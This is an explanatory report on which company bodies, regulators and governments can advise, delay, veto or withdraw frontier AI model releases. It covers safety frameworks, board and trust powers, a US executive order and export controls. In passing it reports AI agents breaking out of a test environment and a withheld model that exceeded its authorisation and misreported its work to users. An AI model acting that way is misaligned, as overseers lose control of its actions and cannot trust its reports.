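# Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released: overlapping oversight bodies and what reform does to their authority

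## Release decisions and the bodies that share them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, draft a contract or look for weaknesses in a computer network. Before release, only the developer's staff and a few testers can use it. After release, many more people can, some for purposes the developer did not foresee. A release decision is the choice to open a model to the public, to selected users or to nobody, or to withdraw it later. Developers once made this decision alone. Government testers, regulators, outside auditors and advisory panels now also have some part in it, and it is often hard to tell which of them could prevent a release.

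Laws need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable", and their definitions differ. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which uses a different test, on 2 June 2026. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model can therefore fall under the order but not the act. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief scientist of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude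 models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. So the act may not cover some recent models from a leading developer.

### The range of release options

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the developer can use, or perhaps even knows about, to one whose every component anyone can download. The five options that matter most for frontier models are no release, release to trusted partners, access through the company's servers, downloadable weights, and withdrawal.

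A company can withhold a model and lift the hold whenever it likes. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. Waiting also has downsides, which affect some groups more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models two groups that want an equivalent of a withheld model: well-resourced attackers, and ordinary defenders such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. If attackers find substitutes faster, through theft, a foreign release or their own development, they have the capability for longer on average than defenders do. Release is still not necessarily better, because Commey also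 counts casual misuse and irreversible losses, and either can make withholding the better choice.

Release to trusted partners gives chosen outsiders early access to a model, often so that they can repair software before attackers have the same tool. According to Commey, the partners gain an exclusive head start only if they finish putting protections in place before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. In symbols, the condition is T_P < min{T_S, τ}, where T_P is when the partners finish, T_S is when attackers obtain an equivalent model, and τ is the public release date. A short preview that ends while the partners are still writing patches does not meet this condition.

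With server access, the company runs the model on its own computers and users send it requests over the internet. The company can watch for abuse, refuse customers and switch the model off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting by giving this kind of access to a small group of users, because the company can then update or shut down every copy with little disruption.

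A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall the copies, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards.

A company can therefore withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights are public. Even withdrawing a hosted model can come too late, because outsiders may already have stolen the weights or "distilled" the model by training another on its answers. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a server in 2022, before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days after the server release. What an oversight body can achieve thus depends largely on when it can act. If it can act only after release, it can still shut off a hosted model, but once the weights are published it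 can punish the developer without being able to remove the copies from circulation.

### GPT-2: a company deciding alone

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company instead published a version less than a tenth the size and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then adopted staged release, publishing larger versions at intervals. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report on this process, describes the intervals as time to analyse risks and benefits. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November.

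Outside researchers could inform OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 model, but OpenAI chose them, set the timetable and judged what their results meant. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* names four research partners that were studying the unreleased model, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. It says that a finding from one of them could change the release plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Cornell's survey respondents gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI treated that small gap as a reason to release the full model and did so, adding that it had seen no strong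 evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's control was also limited. By August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers of similar models chose to stage their own releases, but OpenAI could not have forced them to.

Developers still largely control staged release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the main published schemes for graded access all leave the choice to the developer, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, treats Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in 2026 as part of a continuous practice going back to GPT-2. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says the American government's request to see a model before any other outsider does is a newer development.

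### The bodies involved

The bodies within a company include the board of directors, the chief executive and any internal safety committee. Anthropic's pause shows why it is useful to distinguish between them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, but the announcement alone does not show whether he, the board or someone else had the power to order or end it.

Public authorities get their powers from law. The European Union's AI Office, for example, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

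Auditors check a company's claims against evidence, and professional bodies set standards for auditors. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does similar work as an outside evaluator. In 2026 Anthropic invited it to review internal data and interview staff about the speed of the company's AI development. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence in its conclusions, but accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

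Advisory panels gather expert opinion for people who have the power to act on it. The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which in September 2026 published a brief on OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment. Governments and companies can act on such a brief or ignore it.

### A ladder of powers

All these bodies "oversee" release in some sense, but their powers differ widely. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) does not count warning, auditing or recommending as control. In its account, control requires people who can detect a problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the system while that still makes a difference. Most outside evaluators can do only the earlier steps and cannot stop or constrain the system. The ladder below distinguishes more levels of authority.

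| Power | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Warn or recommend, with no duty on anyone to comply | The UN scientific panel's brief |
| See the model | Test it, or examine internal evidence about it | The AI Office's power to evaluate models |
| Set conditions | Require the developer to do something before or at release | California's demand for a published transparency report |
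| Delay | Hold a release back for a time | A compulsory waiting period |
| Veto | Refuse a release outright | A licensing authority that withholds a licence |
| Recall | End access after release | The US export-control directive of June 2026, after which Anthropic suspended two models |

Delay, veto and recall are forms of stop power because each lets its holder postpone, prevent or reverse a release that others want. The power to give advice and the power to see the model are advisory. The power to set conditions can be either kind, depending on how hard the conditions are to meet. A developer can satisfy California's reporting rule by publishing a document on the day of release, so the rule delays releases very little. A rule that required months of testing before release would amount to a delay.

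A body can hold a stronger power over release without holding the weaker ones. California's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries and incident reports under the state's act, which imposes conditions on release, but the act doesn't give the office access to models for testing. The reverse is more common. An evaluator may know more about a model than any official and still have no power to delay its release.

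Stop authority that exists on paper also deserves some suspicion. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and ask for either a record of its use or an admission that there is none.

### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, given by law, charter or contract. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. Suppose a company's charter reserves every release decision for the board, but the board sees only a summary from the team that built the model and has always approved the release. The board has the formal authority, but the team has most of the real authority.

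Executive Order 14409 raises the same problem between a company and a government. Under its voluntary framework, developers can give federal agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. By the order's terms, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the developer formally keeps the release decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), nevertheless finds that the order builds "significant institutional architecture", including a government-managed review window before release. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Secretary used export-control powers against Anthropic, which RUSI takes as a reminder that a government can also command what companies offer voluntarily. Developers that want federal contracts have another reason to give agencies early access.

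A company's consent does not prove this argument about incentives, since the company may share a model early because it finds the testing useful. A case in which a developer wanted to refuse, and either did so or gave way, would be better evidence.

### Three forms of overlap

Strictly speaking, overlap means that two or more bodies have a say over the same release and the same risk. People also use the word for looser arrangements that reform affects differently, so it helps to name each one.

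**Duplicate review** is overlap in the strict sense. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger of AI automating its own research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* then assessed the same risk, drawing on a draft of an internal company review and on answers to more than two dozen questions. A second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, but METR worked largely from evidence that Anthropic supplied, so a fault in that evidence could have misled both.

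Under **divided review**, each body examines a different risk of the same model. OpenAI's partners divided their review of GPT-2 this way in 2019: Cornell studied whether readers believed its text, Middlebury its use by extremists, Oregon its biases, and Texas whether software could detect the output of fine-tuned versions. If Middlebury had dropped out, none of the other three would have covered extremism.

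**Reliance** occurs when one body accepts another's findings or rules instead of its own. The AI Office can have independent experts carry out evaluations for it. California's act lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's too. Reliance avoids repeated work, but it also passes one body's mistakes on to the next.

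### What reform might change

California's provision also shows how one body's powers can depend on another's. If the state had recognised a federal rule and the federal government then weakened it, the act would require the Office of Emergency Services to withdraw its recognition. Developers would again have to report under the state's own rule, so the federal reform would have increased the state's authority without a vote by the state legislature.

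A reformer first needs to know whether changing one body's powers usually changes another's. The answer can differ for the power to stop a release and the power to make one happen. Suppose two bodies each have a veto, and a reform gives a third body one as well. The original two can still block any release they could block before, but they can no longer bring about a release by agreeing with each other, because they now also need the third body's consent.

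The other question is who is accountable for the outcome. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It applies equally to releasing a model that a company should have held back and to blocking a safe enough model that would have benefited people. When a company, a tester and a ministry all take part in the decision, each can blame the others, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person on record for every consequential decision, but they concede that naming someone achieves little if the record cannot change anything.

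## Finding who inside the company can stop a release

Companies rarely put all their rules on release in one document. The safety framework, a published policy on how a company assesses and limits severe risks, describes the steps before a release. The charter and the share filings show who chooses the directors. Undertakings to regulators can add powers that appear in neither. Anyone who wants to know who can stop a release has to read these together, looking for five facts:

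1. who proposes the release, or prepares the case for it;
2. whom the proposer must consult;
3. who can refuse;
4. who can overrule a refusal;
5. who appoints and dismisses each of these people.

Whether a body can stop a release depends on the verb used to describe its role. A body that must "approve" a release can refuse it, while a body that the company only "notifies", "briefs" or "consults" cannot. A notice that arrives after the decision does not delay the release. It also matters who may amend the document, because anyone who can rewrite a company policy can remove a veto it grants.

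Under company law, a board of directors can order its executives to hold a model back, even if the safety framework doesn't mention the board. That power helps only if the directors hear about the release in time.

### Anthropic's release procedure

Anthropic has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It centres on the Risk Report, an assessment of the company's models that comes out every three to six months. Company experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and outside specialists usually comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,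 whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Ordinarily, then, the board and the Trust learn of a decision that two executives have already made. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, which implies a power to refuse, but the policy has no rule for when the officer and the chief executive disagree. Its governance section also leaves out who appoints and dismisses the officer. If the chief executive does, the officer could lose the job for refusing a deployment.

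If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report, so either can refuse. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already pose risks. Someone must first judge whether its role is major, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision the board and the Trust would be reviewing. The approval requirement also applies to Risk Reports rather than to each model, and it doesn't cover the separate analysis Anthropic must publish when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

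In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy let the trustees request outside reviews of Risk Reports, gave them approval over the choice of reviewers and entitled them to regular briefings, according to the version history that Anthropic (2026) publishes. Under the current text, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The policy does not require a release to wait for their comments. The April changes gave the trustees more information and some control over who reviews management's work, but they did not change anyone's power over a release.

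Version 3.4 also narrowed the check that employees provide. Anthropic must now show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Employees act as a check because they can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one director must receive any such report about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy gave all these people a firmer rule to enforce. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the commitment to delay has covered only particular competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one,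 though the company may still choose to pause at other times. A director who wanted to stop a release would now usually have to win an argument that the benefits don't justify the risk, rather than point to a missing safeguard as the original policy allowed.

### The votes behind Anthropic's board

The Trust has more power over who sits on Anthropic's board than over its models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. The Trust holds the only Class T share and can generally use it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors buy Class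 A shares and can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote between them, however many they own, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven can therefore decide most shareholder votes, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot do so alone. If no majority forms, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders' control starts to end once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic takes the share back 450 days later, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, so the founders could keep their voting majority for about 15 more months.

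None of this lets the trustees refuse a particular model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. To stop a release the chief executive wanted, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected, and those directors would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. That might stop a release planned months ahead, but probably not one the trustees heard about the same week. According to Lichtenberg, four of the five trustee seats were filled in October. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors.

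The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the committee's members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee has no separate role in the Responsible Scaling Policy's release procedure.

The Trust does not have final authority over its own powers. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the arrangement. After the October filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. If both accounts are right, the listing moved final authority over the Trust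 from investors to founders and employees, while the executives kept the same authority over releases.

The board can also amend the Responsible Scaling Policy after only consulting the Trust, so it could delete the rule that lets the Trust veto some Risk Reports. The trustees could respond by removing the directors they elected.

### OpenAI's committee and its promises to two states

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI's commercial company holds the strongest power to stop a release. Inside the company, the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets the ordinary procedure. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. In September 2024, the committee gained authority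 to delay a launch until safety concerns were dealt with, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave up his seat on it. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since.

The committee's power became harder to remove in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI turning its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In exchange, OpenAI made several commitments. The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, according to the Delaware Attorney General's office (2025), and can also remove them. The nonprofit's board keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from the Delaware statement. On safety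 and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, under the agreement published by the California Attorney General's office (2025).

In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

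The Trust's veto at Anthropic rests on a voluntary policy that the company's board can rewrite, whereas the committee's power at OpenAI rests on promises to state officials. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. The promises are not permanent either. One critic told Fortune in June 2026 that it would not be surprising if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement because its structure was getting in the way of a share sale.

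Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that at the time of the restructuring, the nonprofit and the company had identical boards except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's. Any other nonprofit director who wanted to dismiss the company's board would therefore have been dismissing themselves. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, argued in the article that this overlap undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire.

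OpenAI therefore promised that within a year at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. Kolter already met that condition, so OpenAI needed only one more such director by October 2026. Those two directors still could not replace the company's directors without votes from people who sit on both boards.

There is little evidence that the committee has used its power. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. The committee's veto remains unproven under Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard for stop authority.

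OpenAI held back a model in September 2026. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers raised the concerns. Neither account mentions the Safety and Security Committee or identifies who made the decision. The episode shows that OpenAI will delay a model when its staff object. It is weak evidence that anyone can stop a release the leadership wants, because neither account suggests that the leadership wanted to release this model and was overruled.

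A committee also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, a company could weaken its committee by reorganising such a team, without amending any charter or breaking a promise to a state.

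### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers publish less about who decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The February 2025 version named three internal councils as examples but did not assign the decision to any one of them. In September 2025, a revision extended safety-case reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's controlling nonprofit. It answers to the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

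Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 has a clearer rule about outcomes. Meta promised not to release a model that it rates as high risk until it has reduced the risk, and to stop developing one that it rates as critical risk. Internal and outside researchers contribute to the rating, which "senior-level decision-makers" then review. The framework does not identify these decision-makers or specify who could refuse a release that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder, wanted.

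xAI, which Elon Musk's company SpaceX acquired in February 2026, took a more numerical approach in its framework of August 2025. It set limits on measures such as how often a model answers restricted questions about biology, gave "risk owners" responsibility for particular dangers and provided for temporary shutdowns. A numerical limit can tell staff that a model has failed. Someone still has to have the authority to keep it off the market, and the framework did not clearly give that authority to anyone.

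### Grading the documents

These gaps are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

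Board oversight and decision-making fall under risk governance, one of the study's four dimensions. The median score for governance was 20%, but a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, the widest such gap of the four dimensions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks may still need to be invented.

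A go/no-go rule sets in advance which findings stop a release and who applies the rule. Most of the twelve companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto. Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer, G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each, and the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

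Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not match practice, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could earn points for a committee that approves everything, or lose points even if its chief executive often holds models back. The grades are also out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that the company rewrote two months later, so it doesn't include credit for the Trust's new powers over outside review or a deduction for the weaker commitment to pause.

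Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce legally. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to "consider" a pause, it is hard to show that it broke that promise.

### Three oversight bodies that fell short

Earlier bodies show how written arrangements can fail in practice. OpenAI and Microsoft once ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases of OpenAI's most capable models. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that this board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and learned that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the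 joint board's approval, and OpenAI's independent directors found out from an employee.

A later dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said it didn't, but the top lawyer denied having said so. A body can lose its veto in practice if the executives it is meant to check also decide which releases it sees. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk has a similar weakness, because one of the executives who decide on deployment also interprets the condition for involving the board and the Trust.

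Google's external ethics council failed sooner. The company announced the eight-member council on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April, before its first meeting. One member had resigned, and more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council could only have given advice, and Google chose its members and abolished it. An outside body set up on those terms is not independent of the company, though the pressure to close this one came largely from staff rather than from a dispute over a product.

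The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 the company followed its advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, that May, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for such drones despite the vote. Nine of the twelve members resigned within days, and Smith paused the project as the resignations became public. The resignations probably added to the pressure for a pause, but members can resign only once, and Axon lost most of its ethics board.

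### Who can advise, delay and veto

The table lists the people who have a specific role in release decisions under each company's documents. Each company's board, or its parent's board, can also order executives to hold a model back. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and those for OpenAI's staff and leadership, are based on the 2025 frameworks described above.

| Company | Can advise | Can delay | Can veto | Left unclear |
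|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, outside reviewers, and the Trust in ordinary cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; also the board and the Trust, when marginal risk plays a major role | Who prevails if the two executives disagree |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership; Safety and Security Committee | Company leadership; Safety and Security Committee | Whether the committee has ever used its power |
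| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | An internal governance body | Which body decides |
| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Senior decision-makers | Senior decision-makers | Who they are, and whether they could refuse the chief executive |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not specified before release; temporary shutdown possible afterwards | Not specified | Who can refuse a release |

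## Finding which public authorities can test, delay or withdraw a model

A government may be able to prevent a model's release even if everyone with authority inside the company agrees to it. How far that power goes depends on what triggers it under the law, what officials may then order, how long the order can last and where the company can appeal. As inside companies, officials' formal authority can differ from what they achieve in practice.

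### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of President Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, sets up a review of models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It assigns the review to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks. These agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, whose standards institute houses the government's specialist model testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

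These agencies first set a classified threshold, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, labels a model above it "covered". A developer can decline the programme but not the label, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The developer may not learn the result, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate".

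The same official therefore sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, though government agencies would keep the final decision. Under the order, a mistake would have limited legal effect, since the label only determines which models the government asks to see.

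The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, and can then offer the government access for the 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Partners may receive the model well before the public does. If they were due to get it on 1 April and the public on 1 June, the government's access would begin in early March.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the shorter period lets companies comply without delaying releases, because the review can run alongside their other preparations. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that he also said the framework should apply only to models that are a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to every new version. If the framework works as Sacks described, the government will be able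 to see a model but not delay its release.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order gives no criteria for this choice beyond the aims of secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities.

Section 3(c), the clause against compulsory licensing, applies only to powers claimed under section 3, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers agencies already have. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a company whose review took 45 days could not sue for breach of the 30-day limit. The order provides no other appeal.

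De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the order also does not settle when the review period starts, what would justify extending it or what happens when it expires. De Mooy, a policy consultant, argues that the developer should be free to release the model once the period expires unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. That default matters more than the length of the period, because a review with no agreed ending can delay release indefinitely if the company is reluctant to proceed without a clear answer.

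CAISI's own testing predates the order and also depends on developers' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024, and other developers followed. CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some on models that never came out, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The agreements give CAISI access to models but no power to block their release. In a June letter, Sen. Budd's office (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

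### The unpublished August framework

The order left the detailed terms of access to a framework due by 1 August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the framework was complete by then, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is supposed to cover confidentiality, protection against insiders, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

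The White House decided to show the framework's text only to participating companies. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework, so officials chose to keep it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that uninvited companies and foreign governments could not tell how the review would work or who might qualify as a partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

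It is therefore hard to tell how much the agencies have used the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not disclose whether any developer had provided an unreleased one, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight (downloadable) models, for which a test before release would be most useful.

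### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July under section 2(d) of the order, which calls for a clearinghouse where government and industry can share reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs. According to the White House (2026), the clearinghouse receives and ranks these reports and reduces duplicate scanning. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that it forwards selected reports to an existing disclosure service at Carnegie Mellon University. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm finds that the clearinghouse does not alter the separate model review in section 3.

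Gold Eagle, then, has no formal authority over releases. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners that receive their most capable cyber models. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

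Events in June lend the report some support. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reported that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. OpenAI, however, said it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part, which is different from needing officials to approve them.

### How an export-control letter can withdraw a model

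The strongest American power over a release comes from export law, which governs what companies may send abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department usually controls a technology by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by privately informing one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce had regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

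On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied "until further notice", with criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

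The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The letter's effect therefore depended partly on Anthropic's customer records. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans under the same letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

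#### Whether the letter was lawful

Commerce relied on two provisions. One allows it to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for applying this provision to every foreign person regardless of country. The other provision permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that this part of the statute requires.

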